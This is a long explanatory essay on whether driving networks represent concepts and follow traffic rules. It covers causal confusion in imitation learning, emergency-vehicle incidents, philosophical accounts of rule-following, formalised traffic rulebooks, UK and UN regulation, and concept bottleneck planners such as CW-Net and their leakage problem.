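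The starting score of 0.496 was lower than the 0.524 that GTRS achieved without an autoencoder, because the planner was working from rebuilt activations. This loss is one of the technique's known weaknesses. A version with 128 patterns reproduced 98 per cent of the variation in the activations, but the driving score fell to 0.418, so the missing 2 per cent evidently contained something that mattered for driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a similar result for robots, where averaging activations over the whole input destroyed information needed for action even though the reconstruction looked good.

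The results also depend on the length of the list. The planner drove better with 1,024 patterns than with 128, but with 1,024, information about the car's own speed and direction was less likely to be found in a single pattern than with 256. Motzkus and Bernhard also think longer lists make patterns more likely to stand for particular recorded scenes instead of general concepts. They do not expect every pattern to have a clear meaning. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* points out that each autoencoder produces its own list, which makes it difficult to establish whether two models share a concept.

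### Braking because of the brake light

A network can also produce the right action in response to the wrong thing, as pattern 58 suggests. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Suppose the recording has ten images a second and a stop lasts three seconds. The light may be off in the first of those 30 images, but it is on in the other 29, so the rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recording almost perfectly.

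On the road, the car never starts to brake, because the network waits for the dashboard brake light, which comes on only when the car is already braking. If engineers had covered the dashboard, the network would have had to learn to brake for the pedestrian ahead, and it would have driven better despite having less information.

The dashboard is an imagined example, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in video games and simple simulated control tasks by showing networks the expert's previous action. In Pong, a network that could see the previous move predicted the expert's moves better than one that couldn't, but it played worse. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks of the same design to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V and gave only one of them a record of the car's recent path.

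| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the record predicted the human driver's actions more accurately but had nearly twice as many collisions. Anyone choosing between the two networks by how well they matched recordings would have picked the one that collided more.

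As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues start with a network that can act on any selection of its input variables. With 20 variables there are about a million possible selections. To find the right one, they either let the network act on different selections and compare the results, or ask an expert what she would do in the situations where the network's action depends most on the selection. A driving instructor asked about an empty road with the dashboard light on would say that she wouldn't brake, which would rule out every selection that relied on the light.

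Later researchers have tried to make the misleading information harder to use. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes several attempts, including ChauffeurNet, whose designers randomly withheld the car's past motion during training, and RAD, which is trained in reconstructed scenes and rewarded for driving well. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) presents a network that processes the scene and the car's own state in separate branches, so that the planner is less able to rely on the car's speed and ignore the road.

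Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, instead recorded where drivers looked during 71 minutes of simulated driving and trained a network to have high activations in the same parts of the image. The improvement over plain imitation was 76 per cent larger than the next best method's. The researchers acknowledge that even an expert can look at something irrelevant. Gaze also has the same limitation as PilotNet's map, because it can direct a network to the ambulance without indicating which feature of the ambulance matters.

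*Driving on Memory* (2026) notes that planners given only the car's own motion and its navigation command, with no view of the road, achieved competitive scores on nuScenes, an older set of recordings that consists largely of straightforward driving. Newer tests leave out easy scenes or include more situations in which the car has to react to others, and one of these "blind" planners failed such a test. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge in end-to-end driving. A planner's average score is therefore weak evidence of whether it represents ambulances, since it can drive well in most recorded scenes without noticing one.

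### Emergency vehicles on real roads

Cars controlled by driver-assistance systems have crashed into emergency vehicles. *PaniCar* (2025) investigates a possible technical cause, interference from emergency lights with the software that detects objects in the camera image. Earlier research had mostly considered the steady glare of street lamps in single pictures. *PaniCar* tested object detectors on video of flashing emergency lights, filmed with cameras made for driver-assistance systems. The lights, which are meant to make drivers notice a vehicle, can make it harder for a detector to find. Adding a tracker, which follows an object from one frame to the next, did not solve the problem.

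This failure happens too early in processing to reveal much about concepts. The system fails to detect the vehicle at all, rather than mistaking an ambulance for a van. The same lights could dazzle Sarah, even though she knows what an ambulance is. Engineers could check whether the lights cause the failure by filming the same ambulance in the same place with its lights off. If the detector then found it reliably, the flashing would be the cause. The result would apply only to that detector, since an end-to-end network might have learned to use the same glare as a sign of an ambulance.

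The robotaxi incidents of 2026 are harder to interpret from outside. In Austin, the software of what appeared to be a Waymo may have failed to detect the ambulance, classed it as ordinary traffic, or recognised it but not made room properly. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, so flashing lights may not have affected them the way they affected the detectors in *PaniCar*.

The school-bus incident in the same city shows that a car can fail even when it has the right category. The query the car sent to its remote assistant suggests that its software had some way to pick out possible school buses. Someone who knew only that the car had passed a stopped school bus might have concluded that it could not recognise one.

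The pattern of interference that the US road-safety regulator identified in July is better evidence than any single incident, because a repeated failure is less likely to be due to chance. But it is still evidence about behaviour, and investigators could learn more about the cars' internal states if they could sort the incidents by whether the lights were flashing, whether the siren was on and which direction the emergency vehicle came from. If the cars failed only when the vehicle approached from behind, for instance, that would suggest a problem like the unused rear camera in iPad.

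With the car's recordings and access to its software, engineers could replay an incident and read the relevant internal state. If nothing inside the system distinguished the ambulance from other traffic, they would need to improve what it detects or learns. If a probe found the ambulance clearly and the car still blocked it, the failure would resemble that of the robot models whose fault lay in producing the action. More pictures of ambulances would probably not help then, and the engineers would have to change how the planner responds to ambulances.

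## Does a car that obeys a traffic rule follow it?

A car that breaks down at a red light does what the law requires, but not because of the law. Sarah, the human candidate in the driving-exam story, stops at red lights because she knows she has to. One sign that a rule guides a driver is that the driving changes when the rule does. If a new law required drivers to give way to vans carrying donated blood, Sarah could read about it and start doing so the same day, but a network trained on last year's recordings would drive as before.

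### What a perfect record leaves open

A test drive measures how well behaviour fits a rule, but even a perfect fit can't establish which rule a driver is following. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to count up in twos and does so correctly as far as 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When his teacher objects, he answers that he went on in the same way. His training examples fitted both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that".

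Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) by inventing an operation, "quus", that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, her past answers fit both operations. Kripke asked what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus all along, so that she ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57.

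Suppose a car has stopped correctly for 5,000 ambulances, all large and all with flashing lights. Its record fits "yield to ambulances" and "yield to large vehicles with flashing lights" equally well. Engineers can test which rule the car fits by sending a gritting lorry with amber beacons towards a junction, far enough away that a driver could safely go first. If the car goes first, that rules out the second rule, but the record still fits "yield to large vehicles with flashing blue lights". If all the tests took place in dry weather, it also fits "yield to ambulances except in snow".

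Kripke pointed out that what someone would do includes her mistakes, so knowing what the car would do in every possible case doesn't settle whether it follows a rule. Engineers can find out what a network would do more easily than what a person would do, since they can run it on any image they like. But as with block 42 and the delivery van, they need a standard other than the network's own behaviour to call its braking a mistake. Kripke thought that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, and for a car the traffic law matters too.

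This applies to people as well as machines, because Sarah's record is finite too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which shows in what people call obeying or breaking the rule from case to case. On Kripke's reading, Sarah counts as following the rule because her responses agree with those of other drivers, who would correct her if hers differed. People can correct a car too, but engineers have to act on the correction by retraining the network, whereas Sarah responds to correction herself.

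### Behaviour that trainers have shaped

Wilfrid Sellars described something between the broken-down car and Sarah. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), he worried about a regress. If learning a language meant obeying its rules, a child would have to understand the rules first, and for that she would already need a language. He answered that much of what people learn is "pattern-governed" behaviour. It has its pattern because trainers encouraged responses that fitted and discouraged those that did not, and the learner need not know the rule. For example, a toddler might stop at every kerb because her parents have always made her stop. Her stopping is no accident, and the rule is part of the explanation for it, but it is her parents who have the rule in mind.

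Whether imitation learning belongs here depends on what the training enforces. If the recorded driver habitually crept over stop lines, training would penalise the network for stopping properly. Training therefore enforces resemblance to the recorded drivers, and enforces the law only as far as they obeyed it. Engineers can bring it closer to Sellars's case by discarding recordings of illegal driving, or by adding a penalty for breaking the rule in simulation. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK consultation, proposes a similar filter for human data used to judge whether a vehicle is safe. The data should represent drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who "follow traffic rules".

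Even careful training may teach the wrong pattern. A network might learn to stop when nearby cars stop, even though its trainers rewarded only stops for ambulances. The toddler, too, might have learned to stop only when a parent is beside her. Her parents can check by watching from a window. In a few years she will also be able to tell them the rule and complain when they break it, but nothing in behaviour cloning brings a network to that stage.

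### Writing the rule down

Engineers can instead write the rule into the system. Maierhofer and others did this for motorway driving in "Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic" (2020). Temporal logic adds to ordinary logic a few symbols for when things are true. G means "at every moment", F[0,10] means "at some moment in the next ten seconds", and U means "until". A simple rule about ambulances, made up here for illustration, could read:

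G( approaching → F[0,10]( clear U gone ) )

In words, it means that whenever an ambulance on a call is approaching, the car is clear of its path within ten seconds and stays clear until the ambulance has gone.

Writing the rule as a formula exposes a gap that is easy to miss in English. Suppose the car blocks the ambulance for nine seconds, until the ambulance turns down another street. The car has satisfied the formula, because the ambulance is gone. Someone has to decide whether the law allows that, and rewrite the formula if it doesn't.

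A program can check a formula like this against any recorded drive. It could report that an ambulance was approaching from 14:02:10 and that the car was still in its way at 14:02:20. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes a machine-readable code for this purpose, which would show "if and why a traffic rule was violated". The "why" in such a report is the part of the rule that the car failed to satisfy. Checking the formula can't show what made the car stay where it was.

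Progress in formalising traffic rules has been slow. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised rules, and even an early, detailed analysis of motorway rules had given no concrete formula for right of way. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes a German project that formalised three overtaking rules, and notes that only one of the earlier efforts it reviews covered junctions. Later work listed in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) deals with intersections, exceptions to rules, and using language models to formalise rules. In October 2026 researchers were still proposing new frameworks, such as *MakSafe* (2026), which checks safety rules against forecasts of how a scene may develop.

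### When two rules conflict

Traffic rules sometimes conflict, and a formula that can only be true or false doesn't help in choosing which to break. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome keeps the rule and grows with the seriousness of the violation. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rulebook is a set of such rules, some ranked above others. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more badly than x does.

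Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a car on a narrow road with a solid line down the middle, and a cyclist is approaching on the other side. The car has four options, with invented scores:

| Option | Too close to the cyclist by | Ambulance delayed by | Time over the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0 m | 30 s | 0 s |
| Let the cyclist pass, then move partly over | 0 m | 12 s | 5 s |
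| Let the cyclist pass, then move right over | 0 m | 4 s | 8 s |
| Move right over at once | 1 m | 0 s | 8 s |

If the planner ranks keeping clear of people first, not delaying an ambulance second, and staying behind the line third, it compares the options column by column in that order. It rejects moving over at once because the car wouldn't keep clear of the cyclist. Of the other three options, it chooses letting the cyclist pass and then moving right over, because that delays the ambulance least. If the line ranked above the ambulance, the car would stay in its lane.

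Strict ranking would let the car spend any length of time on the wrong side of the road to save the ambulance one second. Censi and colleagues also allow rules of equal rank, whose scores engineers can combine. If a second over the line counts as much as a second of delay, the three safe options score 30, 17 and 12, and the car moves all the way over. If it counts five times as much, they score 30, 37 and 44, and the car stays put. A rulebook can also leave the ambulance and the line unranked relative to each other. It then rules out only moving over at once, which is worse than the other three options, and the developers have to choose among those. Censi and colleagues think that priorities affecting safety and liability should come from national regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

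A planner that works like this passes the test, because its behavior changes when the rule does. In one of their experiments, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room, and when they swapped the two rules, it squeezed past inside its lane. The ranking also supplies faithful explanations in words a passenger would know. One such explanation is that the car crossed the solid line because staying behind it would have delayed an ambulance by another 26 seconds, and delaying an ambulance ranks as the worse violation.

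A reason can be readable and still be a bad one. In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. One was coming the wrong way down the car's own lane, and the other was in the opposite lane. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to slow down before it hit something. When collisions that would be the car's fault counted as worse, the planner kept the car in its lane, which meant a faster impact. A passenger might well object to being in a faster crash so that somebody else would be to blame, and she can object to the rule because it is written down.

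As a specification, though, a rulebook covers only what an outside observer could measure, and Censi and colleagues deliberately exclude internal states. An end-to-end network could satisfy every rule without containing any of them. The rules guide a car if its planner uses them to choose a path, but not if only an inspector uses them to assess the result.

### What the words in a rule apply to

nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Someone can write down 200 rules, but it is harder to say what counts as scaring a cow.

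The same difficulty affects more important words. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticised a draft European regulation for requiring automated cars to leave "sufficient space" without specifying how much. Engineers can choose a number, but then the car follows their number, and two manufacturers may choose different ones. Regulators have tended to add examples instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the UK proposed guidance in April on the requirement about "unreasonable disruption" of traffic in the draft UN regulation on automated driving. The guidance would clarify that a car may still join from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across traffic, even though others have to adjust their speed. A person who reads those examples will usually know how to apply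 the requirement to new cases. This is close to Wittgenstein's account of how people grasp rules, but that kind of understanding is hard to turn into a threshold.

Even a word with a clear definition has to be matched to a camera image. In the ambulance formula, "approaching" is true or false only once some part of the system has decided that the shape in the rear camera is an ambulance on a call. If that part only detects flashing lights, the planner will also apply the rule to tow trucks. It will log that it moved over for an ambulance, which is accurate about the planner's step but wrong about what was on the road. So a written rule moves the question of what the system represents from the planner to perception, where engineers still need probes and staged scenes to answer it.

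### The case made by sellers

Companies now sell this approach to carmakers. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026), a trade-press article, describes software demonstrated by Ignite by FORVIA HELLA, a car-software venture, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung-owned company that makes a reasoning engine called RDFox. The software turns traffic legislation into machine-readable rules and continuously checks a car's behaviour against them. According to the article, this will provide "deterministic evidence" of why a vehicle made each decision.

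That promise goes further than the described design supports. If a learned planner proposes waiting and the rule engine confirms that waiting is legal, this shows that the decision complied with the law. But the planner may have proposed waiting because of the brake lights ahead. The engine's account would explain the decision only where the rules selected or rejected the path.

A demonstration by the companies selling a system is also weak evidence of how well it works. In an independent test, someone else would write the rules and search for scenes in which the car breaks them. LawBreaker, a tool built by academic researchers for this purpose, expresses traffic laws formally and generates scenarios to test driving software against them. To test the sellers' claim about reasons, the testers would also have to change what a rule requires and see whether the car's decisions changed with it.

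### What regulators ask for

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) set the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from the existing legal benchmark for human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out. The government must explain this standard in more detail in a statement of safety principles, and it published a draft in June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

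The first of the draft's ten principles is that vehicles should use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code. The eighth is that they should interact safely with emergency services, which includes responding to their instructions. The Department for Transport wants to use vehicles' behaviour to judge whether they meet the principles. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already adapted its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles, so a network may actually face something like the exam in the story. The department rejected a numerical target for collisions, partly because small early deployments will not produce enough data to show whether a manufacturer has met one. It also considered a principle of explainability but left it out because it judged that other parts of the regulatory system can deal with explainability better.

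The UN regulation, which is not yet in force, uses almost the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted the rules and expected them to take effect in about a month. But the notification that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July describes a draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a parallel text for countries such as the United States and China binds each country only once that country writes it into its own law.

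Under the drafts, manufacturers would have to show that their cars comply with traffic law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a "safety case", a document that makes claims about the car's safety and supports them with arguments and evidence. China has explored a method that relies more on tests, with 12 driving tasks and 398 criteria for obeying traffic rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

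Both the British and the UN standards therefore require the car to conform and the manufacturer to provide evidence. The reasons they require are also the manufacturer's. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they work out what a competent and careful driver would do, but could choose their own method. European law gives some individuals rights to an explanation, but otherwise nobody has to be told why a particular car stopped for a particular ambulance.

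An existing UN regulation for driver-assistance systems comes closer to addressing whether a rule guides the car. The text on EUR-Lex distinguishes what a system "shall" do from what it "shall be designed to" do. It uses the second phrase for requirements that inspectors can check more easily by examining the design, including its control strategies, than by watching the system perform. When such a system starts a manoeuvre itself, it "shall be designed to" follow national traffic rules. An inspector could look for those rules in a planner with a rulebook. An end-to-end network trained by imitation may have no identifiable part that contains them, and the manufacturer would have to point to the choice of recordings, the training penalties and the test results.

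A manufacturer that cannot say what its network responds to may also find the new safety case harder to write. Inside Global Tech reports that regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Engineers who don't know that the network relies on other cars' brake lights may not think to test it on an empty road.

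## Can a controller be made to decide in human concepts?

A network trained by imitation may have no part that an inspector could identify as its traffic rules or its concept of an ambulance. Engineers can build in such a part by adding a concept layer, a set of named units through which the driving decision must pass. "It stopped because of the ambulance" would then be a faithful explanation if the unit labelled "ambulance" stood for ambulances, which training does not guarantee.

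### From picture to concepts to action

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the standard design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. One part of the network, g, turns an image x into a list of concept scores, usually between 0 and 1. A second part, f, turns those scores into the output, f(g(x)), without access to the image. One of their networks graded arthritis in knee X-rays by first scoring signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. Another identified birds by first scoring features such as wing colour.

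Each training image needs labels for the concepts as well as for the right output, and each set of labels has its own loss, or measure of error. In the joint version, training reduces

output loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ is a number the engineers choose. The larger it is, the more training favours correct concepts over correct outputs. Engineers can also train g first and then train f on the scores that g produces, or train f separately on the correct concept labels.

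The design lets a user correct a concept and see what follows. Suppose a driving version has units for a crossing ambulance, an obstacle and a green light, and the car brakes if

5 × ambulance + 4 × obstacle − 2 × green

is above zero. The ambulance is partly hidden, so the scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.95. The total is −0.5, and the car drives on. If an engineer replays the scene and sets the ambulance score to 1, the total rises to 3.5 and the car brakes. Koh and colleagues found that corrections like this made their networks' final answers more accurate. A correction is also an experiment. If setting the ambulance score to 1 made no difference, the network would not be using that unit to brake for ambulances.

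In "Driving through the Concept Gridlock" (2023), Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues put a concept layer into a network that predicted steering and following distance from driving video. This network performed about as well as one using ordinary visual features. The concept scores could help show whether a driver had left a bigger gap because of something on the road or because her preferences had changed. But the network only made predictions about recorded drives and did not control a car.

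### A concept layer in a robotaxi

Researchers from MIT and Motional, a company that makes driverless taxis, have since put a concept layer into a real car. The first preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), calls the system CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network. *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026 with different user studies, so it matters which version a number comes from.

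In the preprint, the car's perception software first turns sensor data into a symbolic description of the car, other road users, the map and the route. The planner works from this description and does not process images. Another module has already done the difficult step for a vision-based controller, getting from a camera image to "cyclist", using categories that people chose. CW-Net therefore tests whether a learned planner can decide in human concepts when its input is already in human terms.

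The original planner generates several possible paths. It combines each path τᵢ with a summary of the scene to produce a list of numbers, zᵢ. A final "reward" layer, R, turns zᵢ into a score for how human-like the path is, and the car takes the path with the highest score. Motional had trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a scoring system that ranks the recorded human choices highest.

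Kenny and colleagues removed R and put two new layers in its place. A concept classifier, C, turns zᵢ into concept scores, and a new reward layer, R′, scores the path from those alone:

score of path i = R′(C(zᵢ)).

They froze the rest of the planner, so training could not change how it summarised scenes or proposed paths. They trained the two new layers together, C to match labels for the type of scenario and R′ to choose the path the original planner would have chosen. The concepts are types of driving scenario, and the road tests focused on three of them: "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the published version used a training set of 130 million scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

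In the preprint's simulations, based on a large collection of recorded traffic called nuPlan, adding the concept layer changed every driving measure by less than 1 per cent. The concept scores were much weaker, with mean accuracy of 54 per cent, precision of 23 per cent and recall of 77 per cent. The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31.

Suppose the car is close to a cyclist in 100 of 1,000 scenes, and the cyclist unit performs at exactly the average. It would detect the cyclist in 77 of those 100 scenes, but it would also respond in about 258 of the other 900. MIT AeroAstro says the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The Rundown notes in *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* that the validation results in the *Nature* paper's supplement still contain classification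 errors.

### Three unexpected stops

The researchers ran the road tests on a closed course and in a private lot. A safety driver sat at the wheel, with an engineer and a researcher also in the car. The dashboard showed a map with the objects detected by the perception system, the planned path in green, and the concept scores as percentages.

In the first test, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the score for "close to another vehicle" was high, and there were parked cars nearby. He manually drove the car further from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car moved off. This suggests the parked cars were the cause, although moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else.

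In the second test, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped in the same place, and the score rose and fell in nearly the same way. Tomov (2026) says in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle.

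The third test involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the score for "close to cyclist" never reached 1 per cent. When the driver noticed this, he began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist but that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

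An observer on the pavement would have seen nothing wrong with the car's driving in the third test. But the score gave the safety driver a reason to be more careful before anyone knew what was wrong, and his caution proved justified. This is the study's best evidence that a readable planner can be useful.

### What "causally faithful" covers

The preprint calls these explanations "causally faithful", and Tomov puts the claim strongly: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." In the main design, R′ receives only the concept scores, so if the planner rates two paths differently, it must be because their scores differ. An explanation that a language model wrote afterward would have no such connection to the decision.

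But the claim does not hold for all three stops. The scores on the dashboard could have produced only the stop beside the cone. For the parked vehicles, Kenny and colleagues used a variant in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the original reward layer, so its scores, like a probe's readings, described what the planner was doing but did not affect it. In the cyclist test, the rule-based system braked, and no concept triggered it.

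Although the architecture guarantees that the planner uses the unit called "approaching stopped vehicle", it can't guarantee that the unit's score carries information about whether the car is approaching a stopped vehicle.

There is some reason to call the phantom vehicle a mistake. Engineers trained the unit on scenes with this label, and on Shea's account, or Cappelen and Dever's, that history helps determine what the unit's activity is supposed to indicate. But the unit also had to help R′ pick paths, so it might have come to stand for "slow down here", which would fit the preprint's finding that high scores went with falling speed. Engineers could test this by having the car stop at a red light on an empty road. If the score rose, the unit would be responding to something other than stopped vehicles.

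To compare paths, the planner also needs concepts whose scores depend on the path, not only on the scene. Suppose a cyclist is ahead, and the planner is choosing between stopping and driving on. If "close to cyclist" described only the scene, it would get the same score for both paths, say 0.9. If all the other concepts also described only the scene, R′ would rate the two paths equally, and the planner would have no basis for choosing. To choose stopping, it needs scores that differ between the paths, such as 0.9 for driving on and 0.6 for stopping.

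So at least some of the units must carry information about the path as well as the scene. That may be harmless, because "close to cyclist" could mean that the path would take the car close to a cyclist, which is still a human concept and a better reason for rejecting the path. But the training labels name types of scenario, and we can't assume that the units learned the concept about paths just because the planner needed it.

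It also affects what the driver can learn from the display, which shows scores only for the chosen path. A driver who asks why the car stopped rather than driving on needs to know how the two paths differed. If "approaching stopped vehicle" scored 60 per cent for the path that stopped, the car may have chosen that path because driving on scored 95 per cent, or the two scores may have been identical and another concept made the difference. Showing the scores of the best rejected path beside those of the chosen one would answer the driver's question better.

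### How a score can carry more than its name

Anita Mahinpei and colleagues described the general problem, which they called leakage, in "Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models" (2021). Concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, and the output layer learns to use it. In one experiment, a network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". It did better than chance even on digits that were neither 4 nor 5. Its scores for the two concepts evidently varied with the shape of the other digits.

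Here is how that could happen in a car with a single concept unit, "cyclist", whose output layer brakes whenever the unit's score is above 0.05. The figures are invented.

| Scene | Cyclist nearby? | Score | Car's action | Score rounded to 0 or 1 | Action on rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | no | 0.02 | drives on | 0 | drives on |
| Ambulance crossing | no | 0.08 | stops | 0 | drives on |
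| Cyclist ahead | yes | 0.90 | stops | 1 | stops |

Checking the unit against the labels would reveal no errors, since both low scores correctly indicate that there is no cyclist. Yet the car stops for the ambulance because the score is 0.08 rather than 0.02. The dashboard would show "cyclist: 8%". That score did cause the stop, but the driver would learn nothing about the ambulance from it.

Training can encourage a controller to use a concept's score to carry other information. A common loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the right answer. In an ambulance scene with no cyclist, raising the "cyclist" score from 0.02 to 0.08 raises the concept loss from 0.02 to 0.08. Suppose clear roads and crossing ambulances are equally common. If both had the same score, the output layer could at best give stopping a 50 per cent chance in each, for an output loss of 0.69. If the scores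 differ, it can give the right action a 95 per cent chance, which lowers the loss to 0.05. In the ambulance scene, the output loss therefore falls by about ten times as much as the concept loss rises.

Raising λ penalizes the leak more heavily but does not close it. With λ at 50, the network could still give the two scenes scores of 0.020 and 0.021, which would add only about 0.05 to the weighted concept loss. The output layer could then magnify the difference. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even when they trained the concept part first, without reference to the final task. Rounding the scores, as in the last two columns of the table, removes this leak, but the car then drives into the ambulance's path because it has no concept for what it needs to avoid.

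CW-Net is open to this kind of leakage because R′ works with continuous scores and Kenny and colleagues trained it together with the concept classifier. The original reward layer had also reduced all the planner's information about a path to one number. To reproduce the original planner's choices, the concept scores would need to leak only that number for each path, spread over small differences in several units.

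The simulation results are consistent with this. If the planner had relied only on whether each concept was present, a layer wrong as often as this one should have changed its driving noticeably, but the driving changed by less than 1 per cent. This isn't proof, because many of the simulated scenes may have been easy, and some errors may have involved concepts that had little effect on the choice of path.

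Engineers could test whether the planner uses the concept scores as their labels suggest. They could round the scores and measure how much worse the car drives, or set a concept to its correct value by hand, as Koh and colleagues did, and see whether the planner changes its path in the way the concept would justify. They could also train a second copy of CW-Net on scrambled labels, with "close to cyclist" attached to scenes at random. If that copy drove just as well, good driving would not be evidence that the units meant what their labels said. In the road tests, people moved the car, removed the cone or changed the starting speed. Those changes show what the stops depended on outside the car, but not which part of a score the planner was using.

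### When a concept score is poor

Kenny and colleagues argue that low concept accuracy can itself be informative. Since they froze the planner, the classifier can only work with what the planner has kept about the scene. If the classifier cannot separate scenes with cyclists from scenes without them, the planner may not distinguish them either, which a safety driver would want to know.

The cyclist test seems to bear this out. The score stayed below 1 per cent, and the planner was in fact ignoring the cyclist. The driver could see the cyclist for himself, so he knew the score was not low because the road was empty. But he could not have known which of several faults he was looking at:

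- The planner might have had no information about the cyclist.
- It might have had the information but too few examples of cyclists for the classifier to learn to read it.
- It might have been avoiding the cyclist as an object of no particular kind, with the information passing through "close to another vehicle" or some other unit.

In the third case, the planner would have been choosing safe paths, and the low score would have caused needless worry. The preprint suggests that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the training loss may have been ineffective. The later analysis found instead that the planner lacked suitable input. MIT AeroAstro credits the explanations with revealing this fault. The Rundown is more careful, describing a low score that prompted caution before investigators had established the cause.

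The case also gives a reason to doubt the label. A unit whose inputs contain no suitable information about cyclists cannot carry much information about them, but it can still learn whatever tends to go with cyclists in the training scenes, such as narrow streets and slow traffic. In this case the score for "close to cyclist" was low, which happened to err on the side of caution. On a narrow, slow street, the score might rise with a real cyclist alongside, and the driver would then relax when he most needed to be careful.

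So the reply is right about some low scores, but an engineer can tell which only by ruling out the other explanations. High scores also need checking, because at 23 per cent precision most are false alarms. When the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rises and no vehicle is there, the planner may have mistaken something for a vehicle, or it may have been slowing for another reason and the classifier mislabelled it. According to the preprint, CW-Net can explain a stop by the scene's similarity to training scenes of approaching a stopped vehicle, but not why it treats them as similar.

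### Could people predict the car better?

A display might help people even if its labels are imperfect, and user studies can test this directly. In an online study for the first preprint, 120 people saw simulations of the key events from the three road tests. One group saw the CW-Net explanation for each event, and the other saw a generic explanation as a control. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken idea, for example that the cone had caused the stop. Average agreement was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the control group. The difference was 1.58 times the typical spread of the ratings, which is very large for a study of this kind.

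The explanations clearly persuaded people. But in all three situations the driver was wrong and the display pointed to a better answer, so someone who simply believed the display would have done well. A stricter study would include cases where the driver was right and the display showed a false alarm. In such a study, people who understood the system would sometimes side with the driver.

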